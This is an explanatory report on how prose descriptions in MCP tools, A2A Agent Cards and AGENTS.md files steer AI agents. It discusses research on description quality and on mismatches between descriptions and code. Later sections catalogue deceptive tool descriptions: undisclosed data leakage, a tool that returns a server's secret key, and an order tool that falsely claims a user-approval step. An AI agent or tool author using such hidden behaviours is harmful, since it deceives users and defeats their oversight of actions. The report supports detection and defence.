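# Natural-language descriptions in MCP tools, A2A Agent Cards and AGENTS.md files, and whether they make AI agents legible

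## The three formats and what it means for them to be legible

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it act. The model itself only produces text. The software picks out requests in that text, such as to search a database or edit a file, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. Without this software, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* puts it, the model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands", opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email one by one.

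A model that can act needs to know what it can act on. Its training data cannot have covered, for example, a booking system that a company finished last week, so someone has to describe the system to the model, usually in a few sentences of ordinary prose. Three formats for such text are in wide use in late 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is for tools, which are single operations that a program offers to a model. Agent2Agent (A2A) is for whole agents that take on work from other agents. AGENTS.md is a file in a code repository that tells a coding agent how to work on the project.

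The text is ordinary prose that people can read as well as models, but readable text alone is not enough for people to see what these systems do. Software documentation could always be wrong or out of date, but the people who read it might notice. Here, a model usually reads the documentation and acts on it, and the work can go ahead without any person seeing the text.

### Who looks after the formats

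The three formats began at different companies, but the Agentic AI Foundation now oversees them all. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block set up the foundation in December 2025 as a fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit behind the Linux kernel. Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and Block contributed goose, a program for running agents (OpenAI, 2025). A2A, which Google started, joined on 17 August 2026. The foundation had fewer than 40 members at launch and more than 250 by that August, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). By 22 October it had 305 members, by its own count (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

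The argument for having a neutral organization govern a format is that no single vendor can change it to suit its own plans. More than 150 organizations, including direct competitors, back A2A, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that such a group holds together only if no member is in charge. This kind of governance determines which fields exist, which are required and what a program must do when it receives them, but whoever writes a description field still decides what goes in it.

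### MCP tools

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems. The host is the application that runs the model, connects it to other software and shows approval prompts to the user. To let agents use a piece of software, a developer writes an MCP server for it, which offers a list of tools. The host's client software fetches the list with a `tools/list` request and uses a tool with a `tools/call` request.

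The current MCP specification is dated 2026-07-28. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported at the specification's release that the project's main software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month.

Here is an invented tool for a public library. The notes after the double slashes mark what a program can validate and what is prose. They are not part of the format.

```
{
  "name": "renew_loan",                    // checkable: length, characters
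  "description": "Renews a library loan for 14 days.",        // prose
  "inputSchema": {                         // checkable
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "loan_id": {
        "type": "string",                  // checkable
        "description": "Number printed on the receipt"        // prose
      }
    },
    "required": ["loan_id"]                // checkable
  }
}
```

Software can check the schema, which is written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing the structure of data. If a model leaves out `loan_id`, or sends a list where the schema calls for a string, the server can refuse the call without anyone having to interpret it. A developer may add a second schema for the tool's output, and the server's structured results must then conform to it. The tool's description can be any string, and the developer may leave it out, since only the name and the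 input schema are required. The schema also contains prose, such as the description of `loan_id`, but a validator checks only that this description is text.

So validation checks only form. If `renew_loan` also charged the member a fee when the book was overdue, the call and the reply would still validate, and the description would still be a well-formed string. A tool can also carry annotations, which are short structured claims such as "read-only", but the server's author writes these too.

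The official definition of a tool's description field is "Human-readable description of functionality", although its main reader is a model. This wording appears in the first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), and remains in the current text, Model Context Protocol's *Tools*. In the official Python version of the current schema, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the note on the field also begins with "human-readable", but then explains that clients can use the text to improve the model's understanding of the available tools, and compares the description to a "hint" to the model. The documentation of the C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class Tool*, states more directly that the text usually goes to AI models, which rely on it to decide whether a tool suits the task and how to call it. A separate, optional title field is meant for end users.

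The 2026 release removed sessions from the protocol, which gave the model another reason to need the prose. A server that has to store something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now returns an identifier that the model must pass back later. The advice on the official Model Context Protocol site is to state in the tool's description how long the identifier lasts, "so the model can see it".

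The description field is "human-readable" in the sense that it is written in natural language, but that doesn't guarantee that a person will see it. The specification recommends that hosts make clear to users which tools the model has, ask them to confirm sensitive operations and show them the inputs before a call goes out. None of these recommendations mentions the description.

### A2A Agent Cards

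MCP connects an agent to tools, and A2A connects it to other agents. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August. The first stable version, 1.0, dates from 12 March 2026. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), companies use it in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Huawei, for instance, has made it the standard way for its phone assistant, Celia, to hand tasks to agents inside apps.

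An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON document that usually sits at a fixed address on the owner's website (`/.well-known/agent-card.json`). An orchestrator, an agent that chooses other agents and delegates tasks to them, fetches the card and relies on it. The card matters more than a tool description does because the orchestrator has less other information. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the orchestrator sees none of its tools, memory, model or plan. It sees only the card and, later, the states a task passes through. This is deliberate, because it lets companies connect their agents "without requiring them to share internal implementations" (Agentic AI Foundation, *Agent2Agent (A2A)*).

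The same invented library might publish this card:

```
{
  "name": "Library Desk",                                     // prose
  "description": "Helps members find and renew books.",       // prose
  "version": "1.0.0",                                         // label
  "supportedInterfaces": [{                                   // checkable
    "url": "https://library.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
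    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "pushNotifications": false },             // checkable
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],                        // checkable
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],                       // checkable
  "skills": [{
    "id": "renewals",                                         // label
    "name": "Loan renewals",                                  // prose
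    "description": "Renews any loan and sorts out fines.",    // prose
    "tags": ["library", "loans"],                             // prose
    "examples": ["Renew everything I have until June"]        // prose
  }]
}
```

An A2A Agent Card describes what the agent does in free text, with a name and description for the agent and a name, description, tags and example requests for each skill. All of these are required except the examples. The full field reference, Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, also includes optional descriptions of login methods and protocol extensions. Most of the remaining fields hold things a program can test, such as web addresses, protocol versions, media types and login requirements. Version 1.0 added signed cards, which let a client verify the publisher's identity.

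Some of these fields go further than an MCP tool's schema because a client can test them against the agent's behavior. The card above declares no push notifications, and the protocol requires an agent with that setting to answer any push-notification request with a specific error, so a tester can check the declaration by sending one. A client can't test skills this way. Google Cloud's reference calls them "largely a descriptive concept", a set of behaviors at which the agent is "likely to succeed". Its shorter reference, *AgentCard*, uses "highly likely to succeed". Neither page gives a figure or identifies who would have measured it. "Renews any loan and sorts out fines" is in effect the publisher's forecast of its own agent's performance. Ghumare notes that routing agents read the skills to decide where to send work, and finds the example requests closer to product copy than to documentation.

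*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a page on the programming-interface catalogue APIs.io, lists 421 providers with a card at the standard address. Automatic checks found that 258 of them (61%) conform to version 1.0. Such checks can catch a defect as small as one missing field, judging by the headline of another APIs.io page, *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026). The 421 providers advertise 2,667 skills in total, but a conformance grade is no evidence that any agent can perform them.

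An Agent Card doesn't have to contain much information, either. *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (Lane, 2026) reports that most of the companies Lane had looked at publish a card with one generic skill, which comes from the service that hosts their documentation. Such a card could be free of errors and still give an orchestrator almost no information about what the company's own systems do.

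### AGENTS.md

AGENTS.md, the third format, has the least structure. OpenAI, which released it in August 2025, says its coding agent, Codex, needed a predictable place to find a project's conventions, build steps and testing requirements. The format's website credits four other coding products along with Codex (Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory) and gives a count of over 60,000 open-source projects using the format. OpenAI gave the same figure in December 2025, so the website's count may well be a year old.

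AGENTS.md is one of several context files, the general name for files of project instructions that a coding agent reads (CLAUDE.md is another). One for the library's software might look like this:

```
# AGENTS.md

The loans service. Staff use it at the desk, members use it online.

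## Commands
- Install: `pnpm install`
- Test: `pnpm test`

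## Rules
- Store all due dates in UTC.
- Do not edit anything in `migrations/`.
```

An AGENTS.md file has no required fields and no schema, so there is nothing in it to mark as checkable. It is "just standard Markdown", the light notation programmers use for most of their documentation, and authors may use any headings they like. The AGENTS.md website suggests a project overview, build and test commands, code style, testing instructions and security considerations. A large project can have many such files, one for each part. The main OpenAI repository had 88 when the site's maintainers last counted. If two files conflict, the one nearest to the edited code takes precedence, and what the user types in the chat overrides both.

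A program could still test parts of the file from outside. It could run `pnpm test` to see whether the command exists, or search the code for due dates that are not in UTC. But somebody would have to write those tests for that particular file. Even then, the tests could not check the sentence about who uses the service, because the facts behind it are not in the repository.

Tool descriptions and Agent Cards describe for an agent what other software can do. AGENTS.md does some of this, but it also contains instructions for the agent itself. If the file lists test commands, for example, the agent will try to run them before it finishes. The file is also clearly meant for agents. According to its website, READMEs are for humans, and AGENTS.md is the place for detail that would clutter a README. According to A2A's reference, an Agent Card's description assists "users and other agents", while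 MCP's definition of a tool description mentions only the human.

### Five conditions for legibility

A system is legible through its description if a person can learn from the text what the system will do, and could find out if the text were false. This takes more than being able to read a sentence like "Renews a library loan for 14 days," which anybody who knows English can do. The definition can be broken into five conditions, and the overdue fee that `renew_loan` might charge shows how each can fail.

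1. The text reaches the person. Whoever has to approve the action, choose the tool or answer for the result gets to see the description in time. If the host only asks "Allow renew_loan?", a warning about the fee in the description does the member no good.
2. The person understands it. A description that says the call "posts an accrual to the patron ledger" does disclose the fee, though only to a librarian with some bookkeeping.
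3. It covers what matters. "Renews a library loan for 14 days" is true as far as it goes, and it omits the one thing the member would have wanted to know.
4. It is true now. Perhaps there was no fee when the developer wrote the description, and the library introduced one last month.
5. The person could find out if it were false. The member might read the code, try the tool on a test account or rely on somebody who has done so. If the server is remote and the reply contains only a new due date, the first sign of the fee may be the bill.

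A description that meets the third and fourth conditions is faithful, meaning it states what the software does, including side effects that matter to the user, and claims nothing that the software does not do. Faithfulness depends only on the text and the software, so a description can be faithful even if nobody reads it. The first two conditions depend on the host's screens and who is looking at them. The fifth requires that the reader have some way to tell the description from a false one. Without that, the reader is trusting the author, even if the description is complete, clear and correct.

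## How the wording of a tool description steers a model

A model reads a tool's description even if no person does, and the model's next action depends partly on the wording. Two descriptions of the same tool can both be true and still lead a model to do different things.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a library member types "Renew my book, the receipt says 48213" into a chat application connected to the library's MCP server. The request leads to a renewal as follows.

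1. The host's client fetches the server's tool list (`tools/list`), with each tool's name, description and schema.
2. The host copies these into the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from, alongside the member's message.
3. The model produces a request to call `renew_loan` with `loan_id` set to "48213". The number comes from the message. The link between that number and `loan_id` comes from the prose in the schema ("Number printed on the receipt").
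4. The host may ask the member to approve the call. Its client then sends the call (`tools/call`) to the server.
5. The server runs its own code for renewing loans and returns a result, such as a new due date.
6. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the member or requests another call.

Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself, based on its understanding of the conversation. The model, rather than a programmer, connects the words "renew my book" to `renew_loan`. It makes that connection from the text, and the server's code never enters its context.

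Hosts with many tools add a search step, because hundreds of definitions could fill most of the context before the model got to the user's message. Model Context Protocol's advice for client developers compares loading all the definitions, which takes about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), with loading only what the task requires, which takes about 2,000. The host still fetches the whole list, but gives the model a search tool instead of the definitions. The model enters a query, gets a few names with brief descriptions, and then asks for the full definition of any tool it might use. The search may match keywords, compare meanings or leave the choice to a smaller model. With any of these methods, a tool with a badly worded description may never appear in the results.

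The same advice covers a second technique, in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools in a row. Only the program's final output returns to the context. This saves tokens, but the context contains less information about what each tool did.

### What the model chooses from

A little notation makes the model's position precise. Suppose there are k tools in the context. Tool i has a name nᵢ, a description dᵢ, a schema sᵢ and some code fᵢ. The user's request is q, and h is the history so far, including the results of earlier calls. The model picks a tool i and arguments x, and then the server runs the code:

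```
choice:      (i, x)  ~  P( · | q, h, (n₁, d₁, s₁), …, (n_k, d_k, s_k) )
execution:   (new state, y)  =  fᵢ(state, x)
```

P is the model's probability distribution over possible calls, and y is the reply. The state is everything the tool can read or change, such as the library's records. The two lines combine two ways of representing a tool. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool as a description plus a schema, which is what the model is given. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a function that takes a state and some arguments and returns a new state and an output, which is how a programmer sees it.

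The code appears only in the second line. If two tools have the same name, description and schema, the model has no basis for preferring one, even if only one of them charges a fee. If a developer rewrites a tool's description without changing its code, the model's choices can still change. Even small changes to a description can greatly alter which tool a model selects, according to the research summary in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026).

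The history gives the model some indirect evidence about the code, since it can retry after an error with other arguments. But the model receives the reply y, not the new state. If `renew_loan` charges an overdue fee and replies only with a due date, the model could call it a hundred times without learning about the fee. A model may also have seen the code of a popular open-source server in training, but it can't tell from the description whether the server still runs that code.

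### A true description can still steer badly

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team that builds a finance assistant on a popular Yahoo Finance server. The assistant handles requests like "show the last month of prices" well. But when users start to ask what happened "around last March", it becomes slow and expensive. The logs show that the model is fetching several years of prices to answer questions about a few weeks.

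The cause is in the description of the tool `get_historical_stock_prices`. It lists a `period` parameter and mentions "start and end" as an alternative, but it doesn't define these as parameters with exact names and a date format. Because the model lacks the details needed to request a particular few weeks, it uses `period` and selects a range that is much too wide. The team switches to a modified copy of the server with explicit `start_date` and `end_date` arguments in yyyy-mm-dd format, and the model begins to fetch only the dates it needs.

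The team is hypothetical, although Hasan and colleagues say the failure is common in real deployments. The repair changed the tool's arguments as well as its description, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Two other cases isolate it better. Guo and colleagues describe a tool that "Fetches the year a particular scientific work was published." Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, but Newton published nothing under that title. When the description asked for the full title, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a web search tool with which Claude needlessly added "2025" to its queries, skewing the results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description.

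Hasan and colleagues explain such failures by the two roles of a tool description. It is a specification of what the tool does and what inputs it accepts, and also a prompt that influences how the model reasons and what it does next. A description that is correct and complete enough to succeed as a specification can still fail as a prompt if the model doesn't behave as intended. The sentence about scientific works was correct, but it led the model to make a bad call.

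The same tool description can affect models differently, even though its accuracy doesn't depend on which model reads it. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* points out that MCP servers present the same text to every model, with no information about which one they are working with. It cites OpenAI's advice to developers, which recommends including examples but warns that they may hurt the performance of reasoning models. Adding an example to a description could therefore help one customer's agent and hinder another's.

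### How good the descriptions are

Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools on 103 servers, which they took from four earlier studies. Official organizations such as GitHub and PayPal maintain 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintains the other 80. The researchers looked for "smells", a software engineering term for signs of weakness that aren't necessarily faults.

The study's six components of a good description come from Anthropic's guidance and 15 tutorials, articles and online discussions. Three language models from different companies scored each description from 1 to 5 on every component, and an average below 3 counted as a smell.

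| Component | What earns a high score | Tools below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explains what the tool does and returns | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | States when to use the tool and when not to | 89.3% |
| Limitations | States what the tool cannot do or does not return | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | Explains what each input means and how it affects the result | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | Covers the tool in several substantial sentences | 79.1% |
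| Examples | Uses any examples to supplement the explanation, not replace it | 77.9% |

At least one smell appeared in 97.1% of the tool descriptions. Official servers did not do better than community ones by a statistically significant margin. For example, PayPal's full description of its invoice tool is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

The 97.1% figure is so high largely because the rubric is strict. The description "Renews a library loan for 14 days" would very likely fail on length, guidelines and limitations, although it might be all that such a simple tool needs. It would also fail on parameters, because the rubric gives the lowest score when parameters are described only in the schema, even though the model receives the schema too. The 56% figure for unclear purpose is more worrying, since a description needs only a basic explanation of what the tool does to score a 3.

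### What happened when researchers rewrote them

Hasan and colleagues then tested whether better scores led to better results. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas, with 202 tools on 18 servers. They first ran each tool on at least two tasks, one that should succeed and one that should fail, and gave the model the logs to keep it from inventing examples and limits. The new descriptions scored close to 5 on every component.

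Four models attempted the benchmark with the new descriptions:

| Model | Success, original text | Success, rewritten text | Average steps, original | Average steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67.46%. More steps mean higher costs, but some of the extra work was useful, since the share of intermediate checks that the agents passed rose by 15.12%. In the 24 combinations of model and area, success rose in 13 and fell in four (16.67%).

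The evidence of harm in those four combinations is weak. Based on the percentages, three of the drops appear to be one task each, such as four solved 3D design tasks instead of five. The largest drop was GLM-4.5's, from 27% to 18% in web searching, where the researchers had to use a different search server from the one in the original benchmark. That change could by itself explain the drop.

The median also makes the evidence on steps look stronger than it is. For three of the models, Hasan and colleagues took the "before" figures from the benchmark's original paper. They ran both versions only for Qwen3-Next. Its success rate rose by 5.6 points, a statistically significant gain, while its average number of steps fell by about a quarter. They also gave it a shorter rewrite, with only the purpose, guidelines and limitations, because its context could not hold the rest. So the best-controlled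 comparison supports the claim that better descriptions raise success, but not that they require more steps.

Further support comes from Guo and colleagues, who changed only the descriptions and held the schemas fixed. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success rose from 33.5% to 44.6% on requests that needed several steps, but only from 59.2% to 60.7% on single-step requests. On another benchmark, stronger models gained less, up to 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may depend less on the descriptions.

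Longer descriptions were not always better. Hasan and colleagues tried shorter versions in five combinations of model and area, always keeping the statement of purpose:

| Area and model | Original | Full rewrite | Best shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 57.5% | 67.5% (purpose, guidelines) |
| Location, GPT-4.1 | 8.9% | 31.0% | 26.7% (all but examples) |
| Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3.0% | 18.2% | 21.2% (all but examples) |
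| 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | 26.3% | 21.1% | 26.3% (purpose, examples) |
| Web searching, GLM-4.5 | 27.3% | 18.2% | 18.2% (purpose, parameters) |

No combination of components performed best in every area. Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference, but each area had between 19 and 55 tasks, so the tests could easily have missed a modest one.

The finance result shows how extra text can make a tool description less effective. The guidelines for the stock price tool usefully advised setting the end date a day late, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. But the limitations section included the sentence "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which gives a model little to act on. Hasan and colleagues suggest that such vague passages diluted the good advice.

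### Does the same text serve a person?

The warning about the end date would help a human reader as much as a model. Anthropic reports that tools that suit agents best also tend to be "surprisingly intuitive" for people, and it advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague. Anthropic's report is based on experience rather than measurement, but it's plausible for facts about inputs and outputs, where a person and a model need much the same information.

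Li and colleagues gave three human volunteers the same instructions and tool documentation as the models, and had them call the tools by typing commands. The volunteers solved 93.61% of the 47 tasks, while the best model tested solved 55.31%. However, the volunteers all had extensive experience with AI agents and could see the results of each call. The experiment shows that experts can work from documentation written for models, but not that they could have predicted a tool's effects from the text alone, which somebody deciding whether to approve a call has to do.

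Text that improves a model's performance can be useless to a person. Hasan and colleagues give an example of a high-quality description, for a tool called Sequential Thinking. It contains instructions such as "Ignore irrelevant information" and "Iterate until satisfied", which may steer a model well but don't describe what the software does.

A more serious problem is that a rewrite can add unchecked claims. Guo and colleagues trained a model to improve tool descriptions without running the tools. Given only the description "Get Walk Score" and the tool's schema, the model produced exact input limits and a warning not to use the tool for real-time traffic data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may sometimes invent limits that the server doesn't enforce. An invented limit might never make the agent fail a task, so the success rate could rise while the description became less accurate.

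Hasan and colleagues used language models rather than human readers to judge the descriptions because, they argue, models are the ones that use them. They did not compare the 856 descriptions with the tools' code, so a false description could have scored 5 on every component. None of the six components specifically covers side effects, so a description of `renew_loan` could score well and still leave out the fee.

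### Interference between tools

The model's choice of tool depends on every description in the context, so the effect of one description varies with the others. Microsoft calls it "tool-space interference" when tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective together. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail the task.

In Microsoft's example, an agent system that can already use a web browser and a command line gains GitHub's MCP server. It now has three ways to do most things on GitHub and has to choose among them each time. The three don't share state, so if one part of the system switches to a different branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. Even if all three descriptions were accurate, the model wouldn't learn this from them, because each author described only one tool.

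Tools can also share a name. Microsoft surveyed 1,470 servers and found 775 tools with the same name as a tool on another server. The most common name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. The MCP specification does not require names to be unique across servers, but it recommends that clients add a prefix to tell such tools apart. Even with a prefix, the model has to work out which "search" the user would want. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that the quality of the description affects this choice, which matters to vendors with competing tools.

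The number of tools also affects how well models perform, though the size of the effect varies. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found only a slight decline in models' scores as the number of candidate tools grew. Microsoft cites research in which large sets of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85%. In Guo and colleagues' tests with up to 150 additional tools, rewritten descriptions improved success by an average of 61% relative to the originals, the largest gain in their study. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that prompt length grows roughly in line with the number of tools, and reported that the coding applications Cursor and Cline allowed no more than 40 tools at once.

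These tests probably understate the problem of similar tools. Guo and colleagues drew 90% of their additional tools at random from unrelated categories, to avoid making the choice too hard. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark built on real servers, assumes in its formal description that tools don't overlap across servers, but a user who connects two email accounts already has tools that do.

The wrong tool can run even when the model chooses the right one. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) tested hosts with two servers that each offered a tool of the same name, such as `send_email`. Cursor added prefixes to distinguish the tools but still called whichever came first in its list, regardless of which one the model had selected. A user could have read both descriptions and seen the model pick the right tool, and the email could still have gone out through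 the wrong server.

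## Whether descriptions match the code

No step in MCP compares a tool's description with its code, and Hasan and colleagues scored only the text. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 17,030 tools, mostly using a language model. Its detector classified 1,907 of the tools (11.2%) as inconsistent. Allowing for the detector's mistakes, the true figure is probably nearer 13%. But neither figure means much without a clear definition of inconsistency, which is harder to settle than it looks.

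### The definition

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is everything the model receives about the tool, so it includes the name and schema as well as the description. C is the code. They compare D and C on function (Φ), which is the job the tool does, and on effects (Ψ), which are the changes that running it makes to its surroundings:

```
DCI(T)  :=  (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act)  ∨  (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
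```

A tool has a description-code inconsistency (DCI) if the function that D conveys differs from the function that the code performs, or if the code has any effect that D doesn't disclose. D is therefore inconsistent if it claims too much or too little about the function, but it can disclose effects that the code doesn't have. If `renew_loan` charges an overdue fee that D doesn't disclose, the tool is inconsistent because Ψ_act contains a new due date and a fee, while Ψ_claim contains only the new due date.

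Shi and colleagues divide these inconsistencies into seven subtypes, which they illustrate with variations on one file search tool:

| Subtype | Condition | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act | "Search local files by name." | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches local files only |
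| Misclaimed functionality | Φ_claim ∩ Φ_act = ∅ | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | No unique Φ_claim | "Process local files." | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Undisclosed effect costs more than a threshold τ | "Search local files by name." | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | Undisclosed effect changes lasting state | "Search local files by name." | Opens the folder's permissions to everyone, then searches |
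| Data leakage | Undisclosed effect sends sensitive data outside | "Search local files by name." | Searches, then uploads the query to another server |

### How much does a description have to disclose?

Taken literally, the part of the formula about effects would rule out almost every tool. Programs write log entries, fill caches, use memory and send requests, and a ten-word sentence can't list all of these effects. "Renews a library loan for 14 days" leaves out that the server records the time of each request, a detail nobody would want included.

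So the definition needs a standard of relevance, and the formal conditions supply only part of one. Data leakage has to involve sensitive data and resource use has to exceed τ, but a change of state has no threshold. In practice, the standard comes from the detector's prompts, which replace τ with the word "excessive" and count a change of state if the description implies that the tool only reads. In disputed cases, the detector also prompts a language model to judge whether the alleged inconsistency is "a significant violation or a trivial nitpick". That's a sensible question, but it leaves the standard to the model's judgment and doesn't specify for whom the violation has to be significant.

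The study counts very different mismatches equally. One real tool it lists should only echo a message, but its code adds the server's secret key to the reply. Another sends a document to a text extraction service and returns the text, as its description states, but also leaves an intermediate file on the disk.

In *SkillConsist*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a different rule for which undeclared behaviors count. They study agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An undeclared behavior counts only if using the skill can trigger it and its effect either comes back to the agent or changes something outside the package. This rule excludes dead code and internal bookkeeping, and a program can often apply it by tracing the code. But it tests whether an effect is observable, not whether anyone would care about it, so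 a harmless log file written elsewhere on the disk would still count.

For someone deciding whether to approve a call, a better test is whether knowing about the effect could have changed their decision. The secret key and the overdue fee clearly pass. The leftover file probably doesn't for most people, though it might for a hospital processing patient records. This test is hard to automate because the answer varies with the user, and neither Shi and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues sort their cases by it. The 1,907 tools therefore include serious deceptions, honest mistakes and omissions that few users would care about.

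### Is vagueness a mismatch?

The ambiguous subtype has a different problem. The formula compares a tool's claimed function with its actual one, but a description is ambiguous when it claims no single function, so there is nothing to compare. "Process local files" isn't false, since a tool that searches files does, loosely speaking, process them. The fault is entirely in the text, and an editor could find it without seeing the code.

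There's still a practical case for counting vague descriptions, because "Process local files" leaves a model about as badly off as a false description would. A marketplace would do well to reject both kinds. If it rejected only false descriptions, the safest thing for a developer to write would be something like "Process some data". That is the full description of a real tool that Shi and colleagues found, whose code inserts a number and a name into a fixed sentence.

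However, vague and false descriptions should be counted separately when measuring how often descriptions are true, because a false description misleads the reader rather than just leaving out something important. The detector is also worst at catching vagueness. In a test on 40 artificial examples of each subtype, it caught 26 of the ambiguous descriptions and at least 38 of every other subtype. Researchers also disagree on how vague is too vague. Under Hasan and colleagues' rubric, 56% of tools had an unclear purpose, five times the rate of inconsistencies that Shi and colleagues' detector found across all seven subtypes combined.

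### How the detector works

The detector, DCIChecker, first works out which code belongs to which tool. It searches a server's Python source for the four usual ways of registering a tool and extracts each tool's name, schema and description. It then follows calls from the tool's main function into the project's other functions, up to three levels deep. It doesn't follow calls into outside libraries, but lists the calls that could have side effects, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of the settings where servers usually keep their keys.

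Tracing calls three levels deep is enough for most tools. In about 85% of them, the chain of calls within the project ended by the second level. Only 4.7% of the calls found at the third level led to more of the project's own code.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, then judges each pair twice, once with the goal of finding descriptions that are faithful to the code and once with the goal of finding descriptions that are not. Shi and colleagues use opposed prompts because language models tend to go along with the way a question is framed. The detector accepts the two answers if they agree, including on the subtype. Otherwise, the model gets a third prompt with both explanations and arbitrates. In a sample of 400 real tools, 153 needed arbitration.

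The detector reads only the MCP server's code and never runs a tool. Suppose the library's MCP server forwards each renewal to the library's main system, which charges the fee. The server's code would contain one ordinary network request, so neither the detector nor a human reviewer reading the same code would find the fee.

### What it found

Shi and colleagues took their 2,214 servers, all written in Python, from the dataset used in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which classified more than half of its 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. Their results therefore describe the servers developers have published, which may differ considerably from the ones people use.

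The servers contained 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description. Shi and colleagues report in their abstract that 9.93% of all the tools had descriptions inconsistent with their code. Among the 17,030 tools with a description, the rate is 11.2%. Inconsistent tools appeared on 775 servers (35%), so a user who connects several servers has a fair chance of encountering one.

The missing descriptions may come from a misunderstanding of the Python software kit. If a developer doesn't write a description, the kit uses the comment at the top of the tool's function, and if there is no comment, the tool has no description. Missing descriptions may be rarer among servers that work. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 servers that the official registry lists as packages on npm, the main JavaScript package service, and tried to start each one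 once. Of the 2,766 tools on the 195 servers that started, 2,759 had descriptions. The difference could come from the programming language or from the exclusion of servers that didn't start. Agents can only use servers that start, so in that respect Afsar's sample is closer to what an agent would encounter.

Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, found in about 675 tools, or 35.4% of the inconsistent ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that many developers describe features they intend to build. The other three subtypes of mismatched function made up 39.8%, and undeclared side effects 24.8%.

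That last figure works out to about 470 tools, or under 3% of those checked, which sounds reassuring. But it probably understates the problem, because the count puts each tool under one main subtype even when it has several faults. Shi and colleagues publish eight real cases, and five of them have both a mismatched function and an undeclared side effect. (They chose the eight as illustrations, so the proportion can't be applied to the rest.)

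The cases are also concentrated in a small share of servers. The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools make up 8.27% of the total but account for 60.3% of the cases. Some of this is due to server size, which the figures don't adjust for. A server with 50 tools is more likely to have three bad descriptions than a server with four. Even so, a marketplace that reviewed those 183 servers would cover most of the cases.

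### Three tools from the study

One server offers a tool for placing orders on the MAX exchange. According to its description, "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution." The code contains no such prompt and sends the order straight to the exchange. Shi and colleagues class this as overclaimed functionality with an undeclared state mutation. This is probably the worst kind of false claim for a tool description to contain, since a model or user who believes it has less reason to check the order first.

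The developer may have been thinking of the approval prompt that many hosts show before a call. If so, the description would be true in some hosts and false in others, and comparing it with the code wouldn't reveal that. The trading platform Kraken documents an MCP server that, by design, requests the user's approval in some hosts but not in others. For orders and withdrawals, the server sends the user an approval request before every call, using a protocol feature called elicitation. If the host's client can't display the request, the server doesn't send one, and the call goes through as soon as the model sets a field named `acknowledged` to true. Kraken tells users of such clients to rely on the client's own approval prompt.

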